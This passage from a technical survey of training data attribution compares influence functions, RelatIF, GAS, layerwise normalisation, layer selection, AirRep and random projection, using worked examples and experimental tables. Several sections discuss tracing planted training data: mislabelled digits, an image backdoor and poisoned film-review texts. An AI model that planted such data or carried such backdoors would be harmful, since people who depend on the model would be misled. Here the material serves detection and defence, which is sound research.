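Here ε is a change in the weight of z in the training loss, and θ_ε denotes the parameters that training would then reach. According to the influence function, the parameters move by −εH⁻¹g, so the budget allows an ε of at most δ/‖H⁻¹g‖ in either direction. The loss on z' changes by −ε g'·H⁻¹g, which is largest in size when ε is at its limit. Dropping the constant δ and keeping the sign gives a score called θ-relative influence:

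g'·H⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖

For a given query, θ-relative influence ranks training examples by the cosine between g' and H⁻¹g. It compares the query gradient g' with the parameter change that extra weight on z would cause, whereas plain gradient cosine compares g' with the training gradient g. The two rankings agree if the training loss curves equally in all directions.

Barshan and colleagues also derive a version, ℓ-relative influence, that limits the change in the model's predictions. Its budget applies to the expected squared change in loss, with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The solution divides the influence of z on the query by the square root of its influence on itself. (The derivation uses the Fisher information matrix, which is close to H when the model's probabilities are accurate.)

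The table shows these scores for the previous section's example with an outlier. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.1). The ordinary example has gradient (0.1, 0) and the outlier has (0.5, 5).

| Score | Formula | Ordinary example | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | g·g' | 0.1 | 1 |
| Influence function | g'·H⁻¹g | 0.1 | 50.5 |
| Influence function with unit-length g | g'·H⁻¹g / ‖g‖ | 1 | 10 |
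| θ-relative influence | g'·H⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖ | 1 | 0.10 |
| ℓ-relative influence | g'·H⁻¹g / √(g·H⁻¹g) | 1 | 1.01 |
| Gradient cosine | g·g' / (‖g‖‖g'‖) | 0.995 | 0.198 |

Scaling g to unit length before applying the inverse Hessian is not enough, because H⁻¹ then stretches the outlier's gradient again. Even ℓ-relative influence, which removes the effect of length, puts the outlier slightly ahead because it still gives extra weight to the flat direction, where the outlier matches the query well.

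On real data, RelatIF returned much more varied and typical examples than influence functions did. Barshan and colleagues used a small network to find the top training photo for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos. Influence functions returned only 2,279 different photos, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.43. θ-RelatIF returned 8,264, with an average probability of 0.92. Another network classified surnames by language. For "Vasyukov", influence functions returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Bakai", while RelatIF returned correctly classified Russian names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

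To measure what normalization loses, Barshan and colleagues deleted the top training example for each of 100 test digits and retrained a logistic regression with the same random seed. The query's loss rose by an average of 0.0106 when influence functions chose the example and 0.0084 when θ-relative influence did. The standard errors were about 0.0025, so this difference may be chance. But the parameters moved only a tenth as far when θ-relative influence chose the example. Its choices therefore had most of the effect on the query that influence functions' choices had, and much less effect on everything else.

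The drawback of θ-relative influence is that it takes more computation. An ordinary influence function needs one product with the inverse Hessian per query, H⁻¹g', whereas the denominator in θ-relative influence needs H⁻¹g for every training example. Barshan and colleagues had to use further approximations for their larger models.

### Unit vectors at every checkpoint

Hammoudeh and Lowd leave out the Hessian in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They replace every gradient in TracInCP with a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and call the result gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

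GAS(z, z') = Σ η_i g_i·g'_i / (‖g_i‖‖g'_i‖), over the checkpoints i

The formula in LESS has the same shape, with Adam's step in place of g_i.

Dividing by the query's gradient norm doesn't affect the ranking when there is only one checkpoint, but with several it changes how much each one counts. In the logistic regression from the section on TracIn, the terms at the three values of w were 0.025, 0.0072 and 0.0000045. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.71 at all three, so each GAS term is 0.071. This stops any one checkpoint from dominating, as Hammoudeh and Lowd intended, but the third checkpoint now counts as much as the first, even though the model had almost nothing left to learn about either example by then. The advice to avoid checkpoints after convergence is therefore probably even more important for GAS than for TracInCP.

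Their demonstration used a deliberately easy task. They trained 30 small image networks to separate frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST that were all labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros split new zeros almost evenly between the two classes, while networks trained with them always answered "airplane", so the added zeros caused that answer. A good attribution method should therefore rank the 150 training zeros first when the query is a new zero.

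None of the four standard methods tested consistently put zeros in the top five. TracInCP did best, while the top examples from influence functions were frogs. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all 150 zeros come first and about 0.015 for a random order. Normalising raised this area for every method, by a factor of up to 25, and the top five were then consistently zeros. GAS did best overall.

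### The low-loss penalty

The standard methods missed the zeros because the networks learned them easily. For most of training, the median loss on the zeros was several orders of magnitude below that on the photos, and their gradients were correspondingly short. This is the low-loss penalty from the previous section. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove a theorem about it for networks with a single output. If the loss is a twice-differentiable, strictly convex function of the output, and either always decreases or is symmetric around zero, then of two examples, the one with the lower loss also has the smaller derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

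This is because a convex curve gets flatter as it approaches its lowest point. The theorem doesn't cover the other factor in the loss gradient, the output gradient, which could partly offset the difference. The ordering can also fail with more than two classes. If the predicted probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.69 and the residual has length 0.71. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, the loss is higher, at 0.80, but the residual is shorter, at 0.67.

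An example with a low loss can still be important. The 150 zeros all taught the network the same thing, so each made the others easy to fit. Deleting any one of them would probably change almost nothing, and a score close to zero is a reasonable estimate of that effect, but it doesn't help identify the examples that together caused the prediction. This matters for security because an attacker who plants examples in a training set usually plants a group. GAS almost perfectly identified the 50 texts planted among about 67,000 others in one published attack on a film-review classifier.

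Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran a removal test on ordinary photos with no attack. They pre-trained a network on eight CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Their queries were test photos that the network misclassified in 10% to 20% of repeated fine-tunings. For each query, they removed the highest-ranked share of the training data, fine-tuned 20 new models and counted how many misclassified the query. On average over five pairs of classes, the normalised version of each method did at least as well as the original at every share removed.

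In the RelatIF experiment, the raw influence function had the slightly larger effect, but that experiment removed one example at a time, while this one removed groups. The results may differ because a long gradient is a better sign of what one example does alone, while matching on direction finds many examples that support the same prediction. The setting was narrow, though, with two classes at a time and queries near the decision boundary.

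### Normalising layer by layer

The gradient norm is also unevenly distributed across a network's layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd studied a network with a planted backdoor, a pattern that makes it label an airplane as a bird, and measured each layer's share of the gradient norm for the target photo. The first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the norm. They estimated that each parameter in those layers counted over 2,000 times as much as a parameter elsewhere. Dividing the whole gradient by its norm does not change this imbalance.

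They therefore propose a layerwise version, which scales each layer's part of the gradient to length 1 separately. At one checkpoint, the score is then the sum of the layers' cosines. Suppose two examples each have a gradient of length 10 in the last layer and length 1 in an earlier layer, with cosines of 0.2 and 0.9 in these layers. The ordinary cosine is

(10 × 10 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 × 0.9) / 101 = 0.21

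which is almost entirely the last layer's value. The layerwise version gives the two layers equal weight and averages 0.55.

In the removal test, layerwise scores did best except when the largest shares were removed, where ordinary GAS was slightly ahead. On the attacks, layerwise scaling improved normalised influence functions by up to 3.5 times. The risk is that a layer with a tiny, mostly random gradient now counts as much as any other.

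### What a cosine no longer measures

Scaling gradients to unit length has become common for language models. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes this as a simple fix for outliers with large gradients. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses the gradient cosine for the same reason when training a small model to imitate attribution scores. The open-source library *Bergson* (2026) offers normalisation as an optional step.

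Making the normalization optional seems right, because the cosine, unlike the dot product, doesn't estimate how much the loss falls. Among parameter changes of a small fixed length s, the best one for the query lowers its loss by s‖g'‖, and one in the direction of z's training step lowers it by s‖g'‖cos(g, g'). The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible improvement that z's direction achieves. This is θ-relative influence without the curvature. The cosine doesn't depend on how far the actual step on z moved the model, although Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that examples with large gradients have large effects.

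We also can't add cosines to get a batch's total effect on the query's loss. In the earlier batch, the two examples had dot products of 3 and −1 with the query, so the step lowered the query's loss. If the query's gradient has length 1 and the two training gradients have lengths 10 and 2, the cosines are 0.3 and −0.5, which sum to −0.2. Treating that sum as the total effect would wrongly imply that the step raised the loss. For the same reason, we can't use GAS scores to calculate what share of the fall in loss came from one source of data, as we can (approximately) with TracIn.

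Normalising also gives very short gradients the same weight as long ones. A training example with a gradient of length 0.000001 can then score as high as one with a gradient of length 10, even if the direction of the tiny gradient comes mostly from label noise or rounding error.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* measured how much further training on the retrieved texts raised the probability of the right answer, and found that normalising the gradients increased this effect. The paper calls this somewhat surprising in theory, since ignoring magnitude ought to make the top-ranked examples less effective for training. It suggests that normalising has an overall denoising effect. This fits the view in Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey that magnitude is important but existing approximations overemphasise it.

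### Long and short texts

A language model has a loss for each token it predicts, and the loss on a text can be the sum or the average of these. For a text of T tokens, the gradient of the sum is T times the gradient of the average. They point in the same direction, so the choice affects the dot product but not the cosine. Text length can still affect the cosine because a longer text combines more token gradients.

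The table shows approximate scores for two simplified cases, both with a query gradient of length 1. In the first, only one token is relevant to the query, such as the name of the right city, and its gradient equals the query gradient. The other tokens' gradients also have length 1 but are at right angles to it and to each other. In the second, relevance is spread over the whole text, and every token's gradient is the query gradient plus independent noise of length 10.

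| Score | One relevant token, T = 4 | One relevant token, T = 400 | All tokens relevant, T = 4 | All tokens relevant, T = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, summed loss | 1 | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| Dot product, averaged loss | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

When only one token in a text is relevant, the cosine favours short texts, because the other tokens increase the gradient's norm without increasing the dot product. When relevance is spread throughout the text, the cosine favours long texts, because the noise averages out over more tokens. The summed dot product is neutral to text length in the first case and the averaged dot product is neutral in the second, but no score in the table is neutral in both.

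When Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) traced facts with unit-length gradients in *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalising.

But unnormalised scores can favour short texts even more strongly when the loss is an average. Xia and colleagues compared selecting data for LESS with and without normalising the gradients. The table gives the test score after training on the selected texts, with their average length in brackets.

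| Test | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (answers are single letters) | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA (answers are short phrases) | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH (answers include reasoning) | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product yielded very short examples for all three tests and did worse than random selection on two of them. With the cosine, the length of the selected examples varied with the kind of answer the test required, so the short examples selected for MMLU may suit that test rather than reflect a remaining length bias.

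Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, also found that gradient norms tend to fall as the number of answer tokens rises, and they normalise for this reason. Xia and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that independent noise averages out, as in the second case above. They doubt it because the tokens in a text are related to one another.

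Measurements in *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper on choosing a teacher model, support that doubt. The norm of the averaged gradient fell roughly in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of tokens. That is a threefold drop between 10 and 1,000 tokens, whereas averaging independent noise would give a tenfold drop. The paper suggests that longer texts contain a larger share of tokens that contribute little to the gradient. To compensate, it multiplies the gradient by log T, which corrects for the typical effect of length but keeps other differences in magnitude.

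In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace much of the effect to particular tokens. They estimate how far training on a harmless-looking example would push a chat model towards unsafe behaviour by comparing the example's gradient step with safe and dangerous directions in parameter space. Without normalisation, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples had answers averaging 12 tokens. But short answers weren't especially dangerous. After training on a group whose answers averaged 3 tokens, the model complied with 1.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate among five groups sorted by answer length.

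The first token of an answer usually has a high loss, because many kinds of answer are still possible at that point. In a short answer the end marker has a high loss too, because the model assigns a low probability to stopping so soon. Suppose such tokens have a loss of 6 and all others have a loss of 1. A four-token answer with both has an average loss of 3.5, while a 100-token answer with only a high-loss first token averages 1.05. The short answer's gradient is long mainly because of its first token and end marker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues correct for this by scaling the update for each weight matrix to length 1, much like layerwise GAS.

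Sometimes, however, short texts do have more effect on the model. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) discusses a length bias in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for training models to reason. Standard GRPO gives longer responses smaller gradients, so shorter ones have more influence on training. A cosine would hide this difference. To reconstruct what happened in training, we should therefore keep the norms and combine the token losses as the training code did. If that code averages over all the tokens in a batch, for example, each text contributes in proportion to its summed gradient, so a long text can rank high simply because it moved the model further.

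## Which layers or representations should be compared?

The examples so far have treated a gradient as one vector covering the whole network, but few people compute the scores that way for large models. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that one gradient of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, so the gradients of 1,000 training examples would fill about 4.7 terabytes. Researchers therefore often compare only part of the gradient, such as the last layer's. That part takes the least computation because it needs only the model's predictions and its last hidden activations, with no backpropagation through the layers below.

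In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the last layer is a good choice and concluded that the first layer is much better for text. Later researchers agree with them about the last layer but disagree about the first layer and the reason.

### What each layer's gradient contains

In-Run Data Shapley uses the fact that one layer's gradient dot product is (a·a')(δ·δ'), the similarity of the layer's inputs times the similarity of the loss derivatives at its output. In the last layer, the inputs are the features h and the derivatives are the errors r, which depend only on the labels and the predicted probabilities. Any more specific connection between two examples has to come from h, which may have lost much of the information that doesn't help the classifier choose a class.

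The first layer of a language model is a table of word embeddings, with one vector for each word (or part of a word). The same formula applies if we represent a word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's position. Then a·a' is 1 when two words are the same and 0 when they differ, so the dot product for two texts is

Σ δ_w·δ'_w, over the words w that occur in both texts

Here δ_w is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector for w, summed over every occurrence of w. The input similarity now reflects only which words match. But δ_w is backpropagated through all the layers above, so it depends on how the network used the word in context.

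Yeh and colleagues show this with the word "not" in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they compare an example containing "I do not like him" with one containing "I do not like to read", the term for "not" is 0.34. It is −0.05 when they compare the first example with one containing "not only", where "not" doesn't negate anything.

The method is called TracIn-WE, for word embeddings. Usefully, its score can be split into contributions from individual words. One hostile training comment labeled "non-toxic" was an opponent of two toxic test comments, with scores of −9.2 and −3.45. The word "lazy" contributed −7.6 to the first score, and "end" contributed −3.12 to the second.

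Last-layer scores were much less specific. With last-layer TracIn, a single training comment was among the top 20 proponents or top 20 opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. On average, 49 of the method's top 100 examples were also among the 100 with the largest loss derivatives, while only 22 were among the 100 with the most similar features. The error factor therefore affected the ranking more than the feature factor did, which is another instance of the outlier problem.

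### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues offer another explanation for the last layer's weakness. Suppose half of the training examples push a bias term up and the other half push it down by the same amount. The bias ends up where it started, so it explains nothing about how training changed the model, but it still adds a large positive or negative amount to the score of every pair. To measure this cancellation effect for a set of parameters W, they compare the total length of the gradients with the distance that W moved:

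C(W) = Σ_c Σ_z η_c ‖g_c(z)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖

The index c runs over checkpoints and z over training examples, and g_c(z) is z's gradient with respect to W. A high ratio means the gradients mostly cancelled.

In a small network that sorts news articles into four topics, the measured ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. Apart from its word embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases. The biases accounted for slightly more than half of the total gradient length but moved only a sixth as far as the weights.

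To see whether this mattered, Yeh and colleagues removed each query's top proponents from the training set, retrained the network and measured the change in its score for the right class. They did the same with the top opponents. Removing proponents should lower the score, and removing opponents should raise it. With biases included in TracIn, the average changes were −0.036 for proponents and 0.011 for opponents. Without biases, they were −0.065 and 0.046, so ignoring these 102 parameters improved TracIn's scores considerably. (The paper's text appears to swap the labels of these figures, but its table gives the expected signs.)

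The table shows the results for each layer, without biases. The cosine column gives the average gradient cosine between two test examples.

| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Cosine between examples | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
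| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | not given | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Yeh and colleagues think that the later layers contain "shared logic" that most examples use, so the gradients of different examples change the same parameters. The two layers with the lower ratios performed better, but the comparison covered only four layers in one small network. Layer size may also be a confounder, because the embedding layer had 3.2 million parameters and the last layer had 440, which gives its gradients far fewer dimensions for telling examples apart.

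### How well the first layer did

The main experiments used BERT, a family of language models often fine-tuned as classifiers. For each query, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training texts and retrained the model ten times. On toxic comments, removing the proponents lowered the score for the right class by an average of 0.100 with TracIn-WE and 0.013 with last-layer TracIn. Removing the opponents raised it by 0.149 and 0.023, respectively. The results for news articles were similar, and they reported an overall improvement of 4 to 10 times.

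The advantage was smaller with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Removing the proponents identified by TracIn-WE lowered the score by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for those identified by last-layer influence functions. The standard deviations were about 0.02, so this difference may be due to chance.

To test whether TracIn-WE just finds texts with the same words, Yeh and colleagues replaced the feature similarity in last-layer TracIn with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. On toxic comments, this score beat all the last-layer methods, with a change of −0.067 after removing proponents, but did worse than TracIn-WE. On sentence pairs, where one negation can reverse the right answer, the change with TF-IDF was close to zero (−0.004), compared with −0.198 for a version of TracIn-WE that keeps only ten words per text.

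TracIn-WE can also connect texts with no ordinary words in common, because BERT adds the same start and end markers to every text. But the evidence for this is weaker. When Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 training comments that overlapped least with the query, no method found examples whose removal had the expected effect. Removal had a small effect (−0.018 for TracIn-WE and −0.006 for last-layer TracIn) only when they froze the word embeddings during training.

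They also tried to correct 40 borderline mistakes by removing opponents. Retraining on the full data gave the right answer 30% of the time. After they removed 50 opponents chosen by TracIn-WE, the retrained model was right 73% of the time, compared with 33% for last-layer influence functions.

### Are middle layers better?

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, argue that cancellation is an unreliable guide to which layers to use. Their theoretical argument is a counterexample, illustrated here with two parameters. Suppose a mislabelled training example has gradient (1, −5) and a clean one has gradient (1.2, 5). The entries for the second parameter cancel exactly, so its cancellation ratio is infinite. For a query with gradient (1, 1), the first parameter alone gives the two examples similar scores, 1 and 1.2. With both parameters, the scores are −4 and 6.2,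 which correctly identifies the mislabelled example as an opponent. The second parameter is useful because good and bad labels push it in opposite directions, which is also why its gradients cancel.

This shows that cancellation can help, but not that it usually does. The theorem guarantees only that the gap between the two scores grows for some query, and it covers the gap's size, not its sign. If the query's gradient is (1, −1), the scores are 6 and −3.8, so the gap is again much larger, but the mislabelled example scores higher.

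The experiments carry more weight. Vitel and Chhabra used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and four models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. For each dataset, they

1. flipped 20% of the labels in a training set of up to 4,500 examples and fine-tuned the model on it;
2. scored every training example against 500 validation examples, using one group of layers at a time;
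3. removed the 30% of the training examples with the lowest average scores, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on test data.

They repeated this with ten random seeds. The cancellation ratio of a layer group had little relation to accuracy after cleaning, with rank correlations between −0.3 and 0.3.

The next table shows win rates for TracIn. A win rate is the share of comparisons, on the same dataset and seed, in which one choice of layers led to higher accuracy than another. The quarters divide each model's attention layers by depth.

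| Layers used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-WE | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| TracIn-WE, ten words per text | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whole embedding layer | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
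| Classification head (last layer) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Most clearly, the classification head does badly, as Yeh and colleagues had found. Vitel and Chhabra recommend middle attention layers, but "early to middle" would be more accurate for TracIn, and the embedding layer is competitive on three of the four models. The best depth also depends on the attribution score. On RoBERTa-Large, the gradient cosine did best with the third quarter of the layers (0.56), while DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, did best with the last quarter (0.55).

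Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. The embedding layer's gradient is zero for every word that a text doesn't contain, so using the whole layer should give the same scores as TracIn-WE, but their win rates differ by up to 0.11. On Llama, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random, so those results are weak evidence about which layers are useful.

The two papers also test different things. Yeh and colleagues explain individual predictions, and remove at most 100 of 50,000 texts in the toxic-comment and news tests. Vitel and Chhabra clean a whole dataset, and they average over 500 validation examples and remove up to 1,350 of 4,500. A word that a training text shares with one query may be the main connection between them, but it probably matters much less in an average over hundreds of queries. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the word embeddings frozen during training,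 so no example could affect the model by changing them. Their results give good reason to doubt cancellation as a general rule, but they don't overturn the finding that TracIn-WE explains BERT's individual predictions better than the last layer does.

### Combining layers without averaging

Some of the last layer's poor performance comes from averaging its scores across validation examples. Suppose training example A has scores of −100, 5, 5 and 5 on four validation examples, and B has −2 on all of them. The averages are about −21 and −2, so a method that removes the training example with the lowest average removes A, even though A helps on three of the four validation examples.

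Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives. Rank orders all the training examples separately for each validation example and layer, then adds up their ranks. Vote gives k votes to each validation example's strongest opponent at each layer, k − 1 to the next and so on down to zero, then removes the training examples with the most votes. With k = 1, B gets three votes and A gets one, so Vote removes B.

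Vote greatly improved the results from the last layer. Among all the combinations of score, layer and aggregation method on Mistral, TracIn on the classification head ranked 12th with averaging and joint first with Vote. On RoBERTa-Large it rose from 10th to 2nd. This suggests that the last layer contains useful information about bad labels, but that a few very large scores hide it when scores are averaged. Vote made the gradient cosine worse on Mistral, perhaps because the cosine already removes differences in gradient length. The comparison with averaging isn't quite fair, though, because Rank and Vote also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

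### Learning how much each layer should count

Choosing a few layers amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Layerwise normalisation instead makes all the layers count roughly equally. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* learns the weights from data. For TracIn, the score becomes

score(z, z') = Σ_j w_j g_j·g'_j, over the groups of parameters j

where g_j is the part of the gradient for group j, usually a layer, and no w_j is negative.

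The correct attributions are unknown, so the method learns from its own scores. It scores all the training examples for a query, then adjusts the layer weights to maximise the average of the k highest scores divided by the norm of the whole list of scores. This rewards layers that make a few examples stand out. Each layer's dot products stay fixed while the weights change, so learning usually takes less than a minute.

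The next table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of retrained models. ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 are image classifiers, and GPT-2-small is a language model. Unlike TracIn, TRAK corrects for curvature.

| Model | TracIn | TracIn, learned weights | TRAK | TRAK, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.114 | 0.239 | 0.169 | 0.233 |
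| ViT-B/16 | 0.097 | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2-small | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.146 |

On the image models, weighted TracIn did better than unweighted TRAK, so much of plain TracIn's disadvantage there came from weighting all layers equally. On GPT-2-small, weighting the layers closed less than half of the gap between plain TracIn and unweighted TRAK.

The objective doesn't rule out the problem of unusual examples. Its maximum value is 1/√k, reached when k examples have equal scores and all the others have zero. A layer in which one outlier dominates gets only 1/k, but a layer that picks out the same k outliers for every query gets the maximum. The paper acknowledges that the weights partly inherit the biases of the method they start from.

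The best weights also depend on what we want to explain. In one experiment, an image generator was trained on pictures that each illustrated a particular subject, style or background. The method learned separate weights for each of these, using queries that varied only that element. On subjects held out from weight learning, the subject weights raised the share of the top ten training images that matched the query's subject from 19% to 51%. The style weights lowered that share to 15% but raised the share that matched the query's style from 62% to 73%. So there may be no single best layer, even within one model.

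### Selecting or projecting

Random projection also shortens a gradient, without requiring a choice of layers. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared it with selecting parts of the model, building on Hinterleitner's master's thesis (2025). They divided the 1.2-billion-parameter model into 113 components, such as the query matrix of one attention layer, and used 988 prompt-response pairs from its fine-tuning data. They paraphrased each pair and checked whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine with the original's gradient than with the gradients of four similar texts.

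When another language model wrote the paraphrases, the full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time. Most single components did almost as well, so this version of the test is too easy to show which components work better. In a harder version, the model wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt, and the full gradient found the original only 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

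The selection method starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy. Dot products add up across components, so the method can try any combination without recomputing a gradient. A small subset reached about 36% accuracy on the harder test, and one with less than 5% of the parameters reached 99.8% on the easier test. Also on the easier test, random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly at 1% of its size, so it had the same weaknesses as the full gradient.

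The accuracy reported for the selected components is probably too high. Picking the best of many combinations on 988 queries will raise accuracy somewhat by luck, and Hinterleitner and colleagues don't mention testing the chosen components on new queries. It is also uncertain whether the original pair *should* score highest in the harder test, since the model's own response may have more to do with other training examples.

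Selection also took far less time, about 4 hours against more than 900 for projection. But those 4 hours covered only five candidates per query, and the stored dot products can't be reused for a new query, unlike projected gradients. The results by depth are also confusing, because in the harder test the early and late layers did best and the middle layers did worst.

### Activations instead of gradients

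Comparing hidden activations, h·h', instead of gradients takes less compute because it needs only a forward pass and the vectors are short. For a language model with half a billion parameters, the last hidden layer has 896 entries.

Activations do not include the label or the loss, so they cannot show whether a training example is a proponent or an opponent of a query, or whether the model had already fit it. This is less of a problem in language models, where the response is part of the input text and so affects the activations. But a response the model predicted well and one it predicted poorly can still have similar activations.

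Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, measured how much these omissions hurt attribution and then tried to train a representation that includes the missing information. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a small text encoder that gives similar texts similar vectors. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, separately on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples after each run. Then they trained the encoder so that its scores ranked the subsets in the same order as the measured losses.

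AirRep also scores groups of examples in an unusual way. Other methods usually add up the individual scores. AirRep takes a weighted sum in which examples with large scores, positive or negative, count for more:

score(S, z') = Σ α_i e_i·e', where α_i = exp(|e_i·e'|) / Σ_j exp(|e_j·e'|)

Here e_i and e' are the vectors for training example i and the query, and the sums run over the examples in the group S. Sun and colleagues use this because they found that each query depends on only a few training examples, while the rest add noise.

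The table shows the average LDS on four fine-tuning datasets that were not used to train AirRep. LoGra is a version of influence functions that uses compressed gradients.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | Average LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 896 | 0.039 |
| GTE-Small, without further training | 384 | 0.077 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 0.113 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.162 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.185 |
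| AirRep | 384 | 0.262 |

Ordinary activations did very badly here, although they were good at finding training images of the right kind in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. GTE-Small's average comes almost entirely from one dataset of safe and unsafe responses, where it scored 0.268; it scored below 0.02 on the other three. The texts most similar to a query are therefore often not the ones that change the loss on it.

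AirRep's lead over LoGra comes mostly from how it scores groups. With a plain average instead of the weighted sum, AirRep scored 0.198, only slightly above LoGra. Sun and colleagues also trained it on the kind of outcome that the LDS measures, which the gradient methods don't use. Even so, matching LoGra with a vector one forty-eighth as long is impressive, and AirRep processes examples about 80 times as fast. The training runs add a large fixed amount of compute. Sun and colleagues estimate that a smaller version, trained from scratch for each new task, uses less total compute than a compact version of LoGra after about 475,000 examples.

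AirRep is fast partly because it doesn't use the model whose behaviour we want to explain. Once trained, it compares only the two texts, so it gives the same scores for any model. It would fail Hanawa and colleagues' model randomisation test, because replacing the trained model with a random one wouldn't change the ranking. This is acceptable for choosing training data, and an encoder trained on the results of the half-billion-parameter model also worked well for models with up to 7 billion parameters. But if a particular model has learned something odd from its data, AirRep can only show how similar data usually affects similar models.

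## How can the gradients of millions of examples be stored and searched?

At two bytes per number, ten million gradients of a billion-parameter model take up 20 petabytes. Shrinking each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces the total to 164 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. TracIn needs a separate set for each checkpoint, so four checkpoints would take 655 gigabytes.

The alternative is to store nothing and recalculate the training gradients for each new batch of queries. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that doing this with influence functions for 256 queries, a billion training tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model would take 11,300 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about $45,000 at the price they give. Their compressed gradients for the same text took up 3.5 terabytes, which would cost about $77 a month to store.

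### Random projection and its error

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with d rows and one column per parameter. We draw the entries of P independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and use the same P for every training example and query. The dot product of the short vectors, (Pg)·(Pg'), is then an unbiased estimate of g·g', as Garima and colleagues note. For any one P, the estimate has a standard deviation of

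√((‖g‖²‖g'‖² + (g·g')²) / d)

For unit vectors with a small cosine, the standard error of the dot product after random projection to d dimensions is about 1/√d, or 0.011 at d = 8,192 and 0.031 at d = 1,024. This error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't need longer projected vectors for the same accuracy.

An error of this size hardly matters for near-copies, whose gradients might have a cosine of 0.9, but it matters a lot for small similarities. If the true cosine is 0.02, the estimate has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time at d = 1,024 and about 4% of the time at d = 8,192.

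Searching makes the problem worse because it picks out the largest of many estimates. Suppose ten million training gradients are all at right angles to the query's gradient, and their errors behave like independent draws. The largest estimated cosine will then be about 5.2 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.16 at d = 1,024 and 0.06 at d = 8,192. A training example with a true cosine of 0.1 would be hidden among these errors at d = 1,024 but would stand out at d = 8,192.

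The error also grows with the lengths of the gradients. If the query's gradient has length 1 and an outlier's gradient is perpendicular to it with length 100, their true dot product is zero. At d = 8,192, the estimate is typically off by about 1.1, which is more than the true score of an example whose gradient has length 1 and points in the same direction as the query's. Scaling the gradients to unit length removes this extra error.

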